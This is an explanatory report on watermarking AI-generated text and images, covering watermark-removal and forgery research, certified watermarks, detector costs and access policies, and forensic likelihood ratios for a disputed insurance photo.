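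If a prompt has only one good answer, an attacker can't replace a watermarked response with another good one. Zhang and colleagues accept this but point out that such an answer can't carry a watermark in the first place. A trustworthy detector also needs a low false positive rate, which requires that most good responses be unmarked and so guarantees that the attacker has unmarked alternatives.

They expect better models to help the attacker. In a thought experiment, a user adds to a prompt an arbitrary condition so strict that only one good answer satisfies it. A model able to find that answer would have no other good answers to choose from, so it couldn't embed a watermark. Models couldn't reliably find such answers in November 2023.

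Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on text from Llama 2, an open model. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for a green-list watermark. For two other watermarks, it fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, judged the new texts slightly worse, by 0.07 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, though these averages cover only successful attacks. The average detection scores stayed above zero, which is roughly the average for text that doesn't depend on the key. The attack had evidently weakened the watermarks enough to escape detection without reaching the fully mixed state that the theorem describes.

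### Do the premises hold?

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both premises on text. The number of changes needed for mixing has an upper limit of

$$t_{\text{mix}}\le O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-g}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}\right)$$

where *g*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the series forgets its starting point. π<sub>min</sub> is the long-run probability of the least likely response, and ε<sub>dist</sub> is the remaining difference from full mixing that the attacker will accept. If *g* is close to 1, the limit becomes enormous. Nobody can calculate *g* for the set of all good essays, so the researchers used an indirect test. They took two responses to the same prompt, changed one of them many times, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from.

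Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest. If the series had mixed, the model could only have guessed, so mixing is evidently slow. Harel-Canada and colleagues add that some good responses may be unreachable. A writer who turned the plot of *Star Wars* into that of *The Lord of the Rings* by small steps would probably have to pass through incoherent mixtures that a strict judge would reject.

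However, a text can lose its watermark and still keep traces of its origin. A story that loses its mark in translation, for example, still has the same plot. Full mixing is enough to remove the mark, but the attacker can stop earlier, as soon as the text no longer triggers the detector.

The evidence against the premise about quality is more direct. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human judgements of whether a changed text was as good as the original and compared automatic judges with them. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77.4%, a measure that falls with both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Human raters judged about a quarter of the texts it approved to be worse than the originals. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers expected later reasoning models to judge better, so this obstacle has probably shrunk.

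The attacks removed the watermark from 26.1% of the texts on average, or 36.4% if the attacker could watch the detection score and keep the text with the lowest one. Human reviewers then judged most of the successful texts worse than the originals, which reduced the 26.1% to 10.5%. That average covers seven types of attack, some of them almost useless, but a real attacker would choose the one that works best:

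| Watermark | Removed with quality preserved, average of seven attacks | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, which marks only the less predictable words | 4.5% | 18.1% |
| Green list | 10.2% | 22.7% |
| SIR, which ties the mark to the meaning of the preceding text | 16.7% | 48.6% |

The figures in the last column are a better guide to security, though reviewers checked no more than 20 texts for each combination. The test also counted a watermark as removed only if the score fell to a threshold that about 2.3% of unmarked texts would exceed. A provider that wanted fewer false positives would set a higher threshold, and more of the attacked texts would go undetected.

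Attacks also take time. One type needed 213 seconds per change, or about six hours for 100 changes, which would deter a student with one essay more than an organisation with a large budget. But anyone with access to an equally good unmarked model can generate a new response instead, so removing a watermark is worth the trouble only if the marked model is better than the alternatives or the attacker needs that particular output.

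The theorem rules out a perfect watermark under conditions that current attacks only partly meet. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks can still keep AI text out of training data, make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, and trace exact copies of an output.

### Cost as a defence

Google's stated aim for SynthID-Image is similarly limited. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and say their main goal is to make black-box attacks "computationally infeasible at scale", which they consider more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the weights. An attack that takes hours per picture could still be possible under that goal. It would be useless for a million spam images but could ruin one important piece of evidence.

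To reach this goal, they test the system against stronger attacks than they expect in practice, including white-box ones. They also control how much the mark varies. The same model, prompt and random seed should always produce the same marked picture, because otherwise an attacker could compare two versions and isolate the mark. Similar but different pictures should carry different marks, so that an attacker can't predict the mark on a new picture.

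The published results for SynthID-O cover image quality and everyday edits but not how much effort an attack takes, so outsiders can't tell how close Google is to its goal. That effort also depends on limits on detector queries, which matter more now that Google has opened a detector to the public.

### What a certificate covers

Some watermarks come with a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, covering false positives or resistance to changes, but a guarantee of one does not imply a guarantee of the other.

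Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Luminark*, certify the false positive rate. Their method divides a picture into *N* square patches and computes the average brightness of each, weighting red, green and blue roughly as the eye does:

$$l=0.299\,R+0.587\,G+0.114\,B$$

The key assigns every patch a random threshold and randomly sets whether the patch should be above or below it. During generation, a correction at each step nudges the patches towards their assigned sides, much as other guidance methods steer a picture towards its prompt. The detector counts the patches that match the key. In an unmarked picture, each patch has an even chance of matching a randomly drawn key, so the detection threshold comes from the same binomial formula as for payload bits. With 256 patches, a detection threshold of 148 matches keeps the FPR below 1%. The calculation holds even if neighbouring patches are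 related, because the randomness comes from the key and not from the picture. As with payloads, the guarantee therefore holds only on average over keys, and it doesn't cover a picture made by someone who knows the key.

Luminark's resistance to changes was measured in tests and is not covered by its certificate. Xu and colleagues applied nine ordinary changes, including cropping, compression and noise, to pictures from nine generative models. None of the changes was designed to defeat the watermark. Average detection accuracy was about 95% to 97%, depending on the model, and the lowest single results were 94.5%. Accuracy counts marked and unmarked pictures equally, so correct results on unmarked pictures can raise it above the share of marked pictures detected. If the FPR was 1%, as the scores of the failed rival methods suggest, an accuracy of 95% means the detector found about 91% of the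 marked pictures.

On the largest diffusion model tested, Luminark affected quality less than competing watermarks did. Its FID was 2.13, compared with 1.81 without a watermark, 4.60 for the pseudorandom code of Gunn and colleagues and 4.87 for Gaussian Shading. But Gaussian Shading survived the nine changes better, with an accuracy of 99.5%. Luminark also regenerates a picture until enough patches meet its criterion, which took about 2.3 attempts in one experiment.

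Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, certify resistance to changes instead. Their detector adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on whether the payload matches. If at least a share *p* of the noisy copies pass, no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the decision. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. This guarantee covers every change within the radius *R*, even one calculated with full knowledge of the weights.

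The radius is small, though, at about 0.58 when σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, raising every value in one of the study's 128 by 128 colour pictures by one brightness level (1/255) is a change of 0.87, which is outside the guarantee. The strongest noise in the study, σ = 0.5, allows a radius of up to about 1.9, or a little over two levels per value. At that strength, the marks on general photographs became much more visible, with a squared error about 12 times as large as without the certificate. A second certificate covers small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Rebuilding a picture with a generative model would usually change it by far more than either certificate allows.

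### Why a robust mark can be easier to forge

A low false positive rate doesn't protect against forgery. Providers measure that rate on unwatermarked images that nobody has altered to fool the detector, whereas a forger deliberately tries to trigger a detection. A watermark can therefore survive edits very well and almost never appear by chance, yet still be easy to copy.

Training a watermark for robustness can make it easier to copy onto other pictures. The decoder learns to read the payload from damaged pictures, and the encoder learns to put more of the payload into the changes it makes. If an attacker estimates those changes from a marked picture and adds them to another, a robust decoder is more likely to accept the forgery, because it processes the new picture as if it were a damaged version of the original.

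Zhang, Dong and colleagues measured this with two older watermarks, StegaStamp and HiDDeN, using 100-bit payloads. The attacker had one marked picture and didn't know its payload. The table shows the share of payload bits the decoder read correctly from the forged pictures. Guessing would give 50%.

| Watermark and pictures | No robust training | Trained on everyday damage | Trained for a certificate against noise |
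|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, general photographs | 67.9% | 95.4% | 79.8% to 95.1% |
| StegaStamp, faces | 83.3% | 100% | 87.7% to 98.0% |
| HiDDeN, general photographs | 53.3% | 62.9% | 62.4% to 64.0% |
| HiDDeN, faces | 55.2% | 68.9% | 60.2% to 74.5% |

By the payload formula given earlier, a detector that accepts one unmarked picture in a million needs at least 74 of 100 bits to match. On general photographs, the average StegaStamp forgery falls below this threshold without robust training but far exceeds it with it. The average HiDDeN forgery exceeds the threshold in only one set-up, and only slightly.

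An attacker with access to the embedding service could also recover much of the payload. For StegaStamp, training on everyday damage raised the share of recovered bits from 83% to 97% on general photographs and from 76% to 98% on faces. For HiDDeN, the share rose by only two or three percentage points.

The tension between robustness and authentication is therefore stronger in some systems than in others. The study covers two watermarks on small images, and each user's payload is the same in every image. It doesn't show how easily anyone could forge SynthID.

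To reduce the leak, Zhang, Dong and colleagues train the encoder towards

$$\max\ I(w;t)-I(z;t)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, *t* is the payload, *w* the marked picture and *z* the difference between the marked picture and the original. The payload should be readable from the whole picture but not from the difference alone. This helped only partly. In a test with 30 marked pictures per user, the decoder's accuracy on forged general photographs fell from 99.0% to 94.9% for StegaStamp trained on everyday damage, still far above the threshold of 74%.

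### Marks tied to their content

A more direct defence is to make a mark valid only for the picture it came from. SynthID-Image's encoder adapts each mark to its picture, and its training penalises marks that still work when copied to another. Gowal and colleagues don't say how often such transfers succeed. They also suggest combining watermarks with fingerprinting, so that a picture passes only if it has the right payload and resembles an output the provider has stored. A photograph of a real flood with a copied mark would fail the second check, but so would a genuine output whose stored entry had expired.

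An undetectable watermark can still be forged. It looks random and differs in every picture, so an attacker can't find a shared pattern by comparing many of them. But the attacker can estimate the starting noise of a single marked picture and reuse it without understanding the mark it carries. *Reject and Report* tested two such watermarks, the pseudorandom code and Gaussian Shading++, and their detectors accepted over 90% of the forgeries when the attacker had the provider's own image model.

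An earlier defence, SemBind, ties the mark in the noise to the picture's content, so a copied mark usually stops working. A rejected forgery then looks like any unmarked picture, so the provider doesn't learn that someone is attacking its watermark.

### A watermark that reports forgeries

The scheme in *Reject and Report*, called Tripwire-WM, is meant to expose such attempts. As described earlier, it leaves the watermark in the signs of the starting noise and hides a short code for the picture's content in the sizes of the numbers. The code has 128 bits, protected by strong error correction. Each bit of the protected code determines whether a number keeps its size *a* or takes the mirror-image size

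$$a'=F^{-1}\bigl(1-F(a)\bigr)$$

where *F*(*a*) is the probability that an ordinary number in the noise has a size of at most *a*. A size of 0.2, for example, becomes 1.41, and 1.41 becomes 0.2. Small and large sizes trade places, so the overall distribution stays the same. The software also masks the bits with a secret random sequence, so that the watermark remains undetectable.

The detector recovers the noise and compares the hidden code with the content of the picture in front of it. It then gives one of four verdicts:

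- **Unwatermarked:** it finds no mark.
- **Watermarked:** it finds the mark, and the content matches the code.
- **Forged:** it finds the mark, but the code belongs to different content, or the sizes show signs that someone replaced them.
- **Unverified:** it finds the mark but can't read the code, usually because of heavy processing.

Only a result of "forged" alerts the provider. The mark also contains a serial number, which the provider can use to find the picture that the forger copied.

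The main test included two kinds of forgery: new AI pictures that reuse a copied watermark, and existing photographs altered to carry one. In the results below, the prompts came from ordinary photo captions and the forger had the provider's own image model.

| Watermark | New pictures accepted | Altered photographs accepted | Forgeries reported (new pictures; altered photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
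| Pseudorandom code alone | 95.6% | 99% | None |
| With SemBind | 16.9% | 17% | None |
| With Tripwire-WM | 1.4% | 0% | 94.3%; 100% |
| Gaussian Shading++ alone | 96.9% | 100% | None |
| With SemBind | 46.2% | 55% | None |
| With Tripwire-WM | 1.8% | 0% | 93.9%; 100% |

Each result for altered photographs comes from only 100 forgeries, so the true rate behind a score of 0% could be as high as about 3%. When the new pictures were made from prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, Tripwire-WM accepted more of them (11% to 13%) and reported 78% to 82%.

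The extra check rarely rejected genuine pictures. Tripwire-WM accepted at least 99% of unedited pictures and at least 85.5% after compression, blurring, noise or rebuilding. Its acceptance rates were at most 3.1 percentage points lower than those of the same watermark without the check, while SemBind lost up to 23.9 points.

Up to 1% of genuine pictures triggered a false alert. At a 1% rate, a service that checked a million genuine pictures and a thousand forgeries would get 10,000 false alerts and about 940 correct ones. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate. A provider that has kept the original output can find it by its serial number and compare the two pictures.

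The scheme has other drawbacks. It generates every picture twice, which raised the time from 3 to 6 seconds, and checking a picture takes about 20 seconds, mostly to run the model backwards. The network that turns content into a code must also stay secret. In tests where the forger had that network, the detector accepted up to 82.6% of the forgeries. An additional check reduced this to zero, but *Reject and Report* didn't test it against forgers who knew about the check.

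The content code is also coarse. It can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, and the detector accepted more forgeries when their prompts resembled those of the copied pictures. The detector could therefore accept a forged picture of the same flooded station as genuine, even if it showed a different person on the platform.

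## What does detection at run time require?

Tripwire-WM takes about 20 seconds to check one picture. That is fast enough for an examiner with a single disputed picture, but a social network that receives thousands of pictures a second needs a detector that is faster and uses little compute. The detector also has to apply the same threshold to every picture, because no person reviews doubtful cases before the software acts.

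### Where automatic checks can happen

Software could check the ChatGPT picture of the flooded station at several points. OpenAI could first run the detector on the newly marked file, before the user receives it. This check is the easiest because nobody has edited the picture yet and OpenAI knows which payload to expect. If the detector finds no mark, the software can mark the picture again or generate a new one.

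The next opportunity comes when the user uploads the picture to a social network. The network's software opens the file anyway to make smaller copies, so it can run a detector and look for signed metadata in the same step. It should do both before compressing the picture. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers building checks into their own products, recommends checking the original file where possible.

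Google has been testing a detection interface for businesses, with companies such as Snap, Shutterstock and Canva, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026). The interface's documentation, Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images*, describes models that look for pixel-level artifacts and noise patterns, so the interface works at least partly as a classifier.

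A search engine's crawler may later find the picture on a web page. Nobody is waiting for the answer, so the software can process pictures in large batches, which uses the hardware more efficiently. An AI developer may also run a detector while collecting training data, to filter out AI-generated pictures. Wrongly discarding one photograph in a hundred would do little harm, so the developer can accept a much higher false positive rate (FPR) than a social network that labels people's posts.

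Finally, a reader may ask an app about the picture. Google offers SynthID checks in its Gemini app, in Chrome, and in Search through tools such as Lens and Circle to Search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings AI Content Verification To Search*. But Google tells users that Gemini recognises only the marks of Google's own tools, so it would not find OpenAI's mark in the station picture.

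People make about a million verification requests a day, or about 12 a second, according to a Google figure that Rijo reported in October 2026. A platform that checked a billion uploads a day would have to run almost 12,000 checks a second.

### Delay and throughput

Google limits embedding delay to a single-digit percentage of generation time, so if a picture takes five seconds to generate, the encoder has less than half a second. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run orders of magnitude more often than embedding. The encoder marks the station picture once, but detectors may check every repost, screenshot and crawled copy of it. They also have to check all the photographs that no AI system made or edited.

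Detection may therefore be the bottleneck. Gowal and colleagues measure its efficiency as the number of items that given hardware can process per second. The need for efficiency also determined the resolution at which SynthID-Image works. A higher resolution would have made the mark less visible at the same robustness and payload size, but would have required more computation.

Video adds other delays. Meta (2025), which embeds invisible watermarks in videos on its platforms, reported that loading the watermarking network took up much of the processing time, even though the network was small. Moving high-resolution frames between ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs) also wasted time, and each request slowed down sharply when several ran on the same machine.

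Meta switched to CPUs alone, which at first took more than twice as long. After tuning, the delay was within 5% of the GPU version's, and a machine could process several videos at once without slowing down. These results are for embedding, but a video detector also has to decode frames and load a network, so it probably faces similar delays.

Watermarks can make videos more expensive to deliver. The first version of Meta's video watermark needed about 20% more data for the same video quality, which added to the cost of every view. Meta greatly reduced this increase by choosing which frames to mark.

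### An illustrative cost comparison

Suppose a platform receives *N* pictures a day, a detector needs *t* seconds of GPU time for each, and a GPU costs *c* dollars an hour. The daily cost in dollars is

$$\text{cost}=\frac{N\,t\,c}{3600}$$

The table assumes a billion pictures a day and a price of $2 an hour. The processing times are invented and show only how the costs compare.

| Detector | GPU time per picture | GPUs running all day | Daily cost |
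|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 0.001 seconds | 12 | $560 |
| Larger, more robust decoder | 0.02 seconds | 230 | $11,100 |
| Diffusion model run backwards, 50 steps | 2 seconds | 23,000 | $1.1 million |
| Small decoder, then larger one | 0.0014 seconds on average | 16 | $770 |

Running a diffusion model backwards takes a lot of computation because a large network has to process the picture at every step. Each step also needs the result of the one before, so extra GPUs let the platform check more pictures at once but do little to shorten the wait for any one picture. Checking for the watermarks of ten such models could cost $11 million a day.

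The last row shows a cascade, in which a cheap detector checks every picture and a more expensive one checks only those the first passes on. Gowal and colleagues mention cascades as a way to trade robustness for efficiency. Suppose 1% of the pictures are marked, and the small decoder uses a lenient threshold that passes on 95% of the marked pictures and 1% of the unmarked ones. The larger decoder then checks only 19.4 million pictures, and the total cost falls from $11,100 to about $770.

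However, the small decoder also rejects 500,000 marked pictures a day, some of which the larger one would have found. Most of these will be heavily edited, so the cascade is weakest against people who try to evade detection. The cascade's FPR can't be higher than that of the larger decoder alone, because a picture has to pass both decoders to be flagged.

A platform could instead accept clear positives from the small decoder and send everything else to the larger one. The larger decoder would then check every marked picture the small one missed, but the platform would save almost nothing, because it would still send the larger decoder the 99% of pictures that are unmarked. False positives from the two decoders would also add up.

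If a picture's signed metadata includes a valid credential stating that OpenAI's software generated it, a platform can label the picture without running a watermark detector. The platform can also reuse the result for an exact copy of a file it has already checked. It still needs to run the detector on a new file that has no metadata, such as a screenshot.

### Many providers and versions

A platform that wants to recognise most AI images needs more than one detector. The European Broadcasting Union's survey of tools available to journalists (EBU, 2026) described separate services from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and its detector doesn't check for SynthID. At the time of the survey, Google's and OpenAI's detectors each recognised only their own company's content, although both companies used SynthID.

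Each additional detector requires more computation and raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose five companies each have three versions of a watermark in circulation, and a platform tests every picture for all 15. If each test has an FPR of 0.1%, up to 1.5% of unmarked pictures will trigger at least one of them. To keep the overall rate at 0.1%, each test would need an FPR of about one in 15,000, and would miss more marked pictures. Separate keys for each customer would add more tests, unless one detector can find the mark and then identify the customer from the payload.

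Watermark versions accumulate because a provider can't recall marks already in circulation. If an OpenAI user posted a picture in 2026, copies of it will still carry the 2026 mark in 2031. A better decoder helps with both old and new pictures, but a better encoder helps only with new ones. Gowal and colleagues therefore prioritise defences that the encoder has to provide, such as enough variety between marks, because Google can't add them to pictures it has already released.

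Old versions of a watermark also keep their weaknesses. If someone learns to forge the 2026 mark, a better mark in 2028 doesn't stop the forgeries as long as detectors still accept the old one. Retiring the old decoder would stop them, but it would also make every picture genuinely marked in 2026 undetectable.

If companies share one watermark, a platform needs only one decoder for all of them, plus any older versions, and the payload can distinguish the companies. But a weakness in the shared watermark could affect every company that uses it. Gowal and colleagues also warn that openly releasing a model similar to Google's internal ones could make those easier to attack.

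A company's adoption of SynthID doesn't guarantee that the shared detector covers it. Search Engine Journal named the voice company ElevenLabs as an adopter, but ElevenLabs wasn't among the four companies that Rijo listed for Google's public portal in October.

### Secret and public detectors

If only the provider can run a detector, everyone else has to rely on the provider to check content and report the results honestly. A public detector lets newspapers, voters and rival companies check for themselves, but it also lets attackers test whether they have removed a watermark.

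A provider can limit what attackers learn by restricting the number of queries and the detail in each answer. An answer of "detected" or "not detected" helps an attacker less than a numerical score, which shows whether each small edit brought the image closer to the threshold. The Gemini app allows about ten image checks in 24 hours, which is enough for most users but too few for many automated attacks, although an attacker could open several accounts.

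Such limits also rule out checking every upload. The platform could instead send all its pictures to a high-volume service run by the provider. But a billion pictures a day, at half a megabyte each, would amount to 500 terabytes, and the provider would see everything that the platform's users posted. Running the decoder on the platform's own machines would avoid both problems, but each additional copy would increase the risk of an insider or a thief leaking the decoder.

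### The SynthID portal

Google announced its dedicated detector in May 2025, at first for early testers (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants to be working journalists or verification professionals and to use a corporate account, partly "for security reasons". On October 7, 2026, Google announced that the detector was open to everyone.

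Users upload an image, video or audio file in one of 20 formats to the portal, which returns "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark. Rijo reports that the portal has daily limits and that its terms ban automated bulk checks. The portal deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. According to its documentation, which gives no accuracy rates, the detector can in very rare cases report a mark in content that never had one.

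The portal requires an account from Google, Apple or OpenAI, and a Google representative confirmed to Simons that there is no other way to use it. Accounts make daily limits easier to enforce, but they exclude people who avoid these companies.

Google has already updated the detector, after Full Fact's investigation, so the same file may get a different answer on a later date.

### Detectors for text

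Access to text detectors is much more restricted. In early December 2026, Anthropic still offered detection of Claude's text watermark only as a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply. Anthropic also admits selected businesses that need to check their own Claude outputs to comply with the EU AI Act. It plans to widen access but gives no date. It offers a free public checker for signed metadata in files.

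These rules don't generally provide for a social network that wants to check its users' posts, so Claude's text watermark is of little use for run-time detection outside Anthropic and the organisations it approves.

OpenAI applies its text watermark, textGrain, to ChatGPT's answers in the EU and offers it to developers worldwide. The detector is open only to approved research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance or how people understand detection results. Developers who turn on the watermark don't automatically get access to the detector.

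Restricting access to the detector makes it harder for someone to keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flags it. It also means that an employee or student accused of using Claude cannot repeat the test independently.

| Detector | Marks it looks for | Who can use it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID portal | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Daily limits, no bulk checks |
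| Gemini app | Google only | Signed-in users | About 10 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files in 24 hours |
| OpenAI's interface for developers | OpenAI only | Developers with an OpenAI account | One file per request, strict rate limits |
| Meta's detector | Meta only | The public, as a preview | Videos up to 50 MB |
| Claude text detection | Claude text | Approved organisations | Access by application |
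| textGrain detection | OpenAI text | Approved research institutions | Access by application |

OpenAI's interface comes closest to what a platform needs, because it returns the finished result in the same response. But OpenAI grants higher limits mainly for public-interest work, such as fact-checking and research, and excludes general business uses. A large commercial platform would probably need a separate agreement.

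### Acting on a positive result

A platform that finds OpenAI's mark in the station picture can label the picture automatically. The label should state only what the mark shows, for example "processed with an OpenAI tool". It shouldn't call the picture fake, because the mark can't show that.

Removing a post or punishing a user requires more evidence. Google Cloud forbids customers to use its interface's output as the sole basis for takedowns or sanctions, and OpenAI advises human review of high-stakes automated decisions.

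If a platform receives a billion mostly unmarked uploads a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce up to a million false positives daily, far too many to check by hand. A rate of one in a million would produce about a thousand, so the platform could label positives automatically and have staff review only the cases that users dispute.

The software also has to identify what kind of mark it has found. Meta uses invisible watermarks to detect AI videos, to show who posted a video first, and to show which camera recorded it. If these uses share a detector, finding a mark doesn't show that AI was involved, so the software has to read the payload before it adds an AI label.

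### Acting on a negative or uncertain result

After a negative result, a platform should leave the picture unlabelled rather than add a label such as "authentic" or "made by a person", because the detector can miss AI images. EBU cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping.

Within one service, a negative result can also be stronger evidence in some languages than in others. OpenAI tested textGrain in the 24 official EU languages, using 500 prompts translated from English. At an FPR of 1%, the detector found 69.0% of the marked texts in Spanish but only 42.2% in Romanian, so a negative result would be weaker evidence about a Romanian text than about a Spanish one. OpenAI then strengthened the mark in languages with detection rates below 60%.

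The software needs a default action for uncertain results. The Gemini app can report that a result is unclear, but the SynthID portal gives only two answers, and "not detected" means that it found no confident signal, which covers borderline pictures as well as those with no sign of a mark. A platform with access to the underlying score could send borderline pictures to a slower decoder. If the result remained uncertain, the platform could publish the picture without a label and check it again if many people began to share it, so that the extra computation would go to the pictures with the most viewers.

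Signed metadata and watermarks may also disagree. OpenAI's interface reports signed metadata and SynthID watermarks separately, without an overall verdict. If a trusted credential in the metadata names OpenAI and states that AI generated the picture, a platform can label the picture even if the detector finds no watermark. If the credential is invalid, OpenAI advises against treating it as reliable evidence, but a watermark in the same picture would still count as evidence.

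Results can also go out of date, because an improved decoder may find marks that an earlier one missed. A platform that stores the decoder's version with each result can tell which negative results to check again after an update.

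## What does forensic analysis of a single item require?

A social network can label the picture of the flooded station as soon as a detector finds OpenAI's mark, and remove the label if it proves wrong. Suppose a kiosk owner sends the same picture to an insurer as proof of water damage. The insurer doubts that the station flooded and hires an examiner, who has to work out whether OpenAI's system made the picture, perhaps for a particular customer, and how confident anyone can be in the answer.

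| | Run-time detection | Forensic detection |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this upload carry a known mark? | Did this system, or this customer, produce this item? |
| Time available | Milliseconds to seconds | Hours to weeks |
| Evidence | The uploaded file | Several copies, the mark, metadata, logs, witnesses |
| Threshold | The same for every item | Set for the case, allowing for every test |
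| Cost of error | Wrong or missing labels, across millions of items | A false accusation, or the rejection of genuine evidence |
| Output | An automatic action, such as a label | A written conclusion with error rates and alternatives |

More time doesn't always produce better evidence. If a platform's detector flagged the picture and the examiner runs the same detector on the same file, the second positive adds nothing, because the detector would repeat any mistake it made the first time.

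### The steps of an examination

Before running any test, the examiner writes down the explanations to compare. OpenAI's system may have invented the whole scene, or the kiosk owner may have used an OpenAI tool to tidy up a real photograph. Someone may have copied the mark onto a real photograph. The picture may also be unmarked, in which case a positive result would be a chance error. The examination then goes roughly as follows:

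1. Preserve the file and its history. The examiner computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does, and works only on copies. The notes record who supplied the file, when, and which apps it had passed through.
2. Find the best copy. The insurer's version may have gone through a messaging app, while the owner's phone still holds the original. An image search may also find an earlier or larger version. The copy with the least processing usually retains the most of the mark.
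3. List the relevant keys and versions. A picture that someone posted in 2024 can't have left the generator with a mark introduced in 2026, so the date shortens the list.
4. Undo likely crops and rescaling. If an uncropped version exists, ordinary software can align the two. Otherwise the examiner tries the standard sizes of the platforms that handled the picture.
5. Locate the marked regions. Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports that Google's detector can identify marked regions in partly edited images.
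6. Read the payload, if there is one, or compare it with that of a suspected source if it is too damaged to read in full.
7. Report the result with its error rates, the tests that found nothing, and the explanations that remain possible.

Several of these steps depend on the provider, because outsiders rarely hold the key and a public portal may give a verdict without a score. The examiner may therefore have to ask OpenAI to run the tests. The report should also name the decoder's version.

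### Why every test counts

Suppose the examiner tests three copies of the picture for 15 watermark versions, trying 20 combinations of crop and size each time, for a total of 900 tests. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% per test, an unmarked picture would have about a 59% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent.

The 900 tests aren't independent, since the copies show the same picture and neighbouring crops overlap. Making the threshold 900 times stricter is therefore safe but stricter than necessary. It is more exact to run the same 900-test search on thousands of unmarked pictures and record the highest score for each. The disputed picture's highest score then has to exceed nearly all of those.

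The examiner also has to count tests that other people ran. If the insurer ran 2,000 claim pictures through a detector with an FPR of 0.1% and sent the examiner only the one that was flagged, it could easily be a false positive, because about two should occur by chance.

### A likelihood ratio for the insurance claim

Forensic scientists often express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the finding under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it:

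$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

Here *E* is the finding, and *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub> are the two explanations. To apply the formula to a positive result, suppose that:

- the detector finds 90% of OpenAI's marks after the kind of processing this picture has had;
- the FPR of the whole search is 0.01%;
- 30% of the invented pictures in insurance claims come from OpenAI's tools;
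- claimants have edited 2% of their real photographs with those tools;
- another 0.1% of real photographs carry a forged mark that the detector accepts.

These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the question:

| Explanations compared | Chance of a positive under the first | Chance under the second | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI tool processed the picture, or the picture is unmarked | 90% | 0.01% | 9,000 |
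| AI invented the flood, or the photograph is real | 27% | 1.91% | 14 |

If the insurer put the chance that the flood was AI-generated at 5% before the test, the positive result raises it to only 43%. A better detector would hardly help, because nearly all the marked photographs in this example got their marks from ordinary editing. Even with no chance errors, the ratio in the second row would stay at about 14.

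The 5% is a judgement about the claimant and the weather as much as about the picture. An examiner can therefore report the ratio and its assumptions, and leave the insurer or the court to set the starting odds.

A bare "detected" also does not distinguish strong positives from weak ones. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for unmarked pictures and 6 for marked ones. A score of 3.1 passes the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, but it is almost as unusual for a marked picture as for an unmarked one, so its likelihood ratio is only about 1.8, compared with about 160,000 for a score of 5. An examiner who can get the score from the provider should use it.

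### Logs, metadata and classifiers

The provider's logs could show whether AI invented the flood, which the watermark alone does not establish. Suppose OpenAI finds a stored picture that matches the insurer's copy, and the log shows that a user made it from a text prompt without uploading a photograph. If OpenAI would find such a record for 95% of marked pictures of invented floods and only 1% of marked photographs, the record has a likelihood ratio of 95. It would raise the probability that AI invented the flood from 43% to about 99%.

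The examiner can multiply the two ratios because the second already takes the mark into account. In general, for two findings *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(E_1\mid H_1)}{P(E_1\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H_1)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,H_2)}$$

Multiplying ratios that someone estimated separately overstates the evidence if the findings tend to occur together.

A valid OpenAI signature in the metadata, for example, would make it very unlikely that the watermark detector had found a match by chance, since a chance match would not come with a signature. But if the kiosk owner had used ChatGPT to tidy up a real photograph, OpenAI's software could have added both the signature and the watermark. The two together would then not help to show whether the flood was real, unless the signed record also described the edit.

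A fingerprint search can find the provider's stored picture even when the payload is unreadable. If the examiner instead finds the record through the payload, the record's existence is weak additional evidence. The examiner needs to check whether the stored picture closely resembles the disputed one.

A classifier might add evidence from lighting, texture or other traits. But if its developers trained it on outputs that all carried a watermark, it may have learned to recognise the watermark, in which case the examiner would count the watermark twice. Running the classifier on unmarked outputs of the same model would help show whether this had happened.

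### Human text that a model corrected

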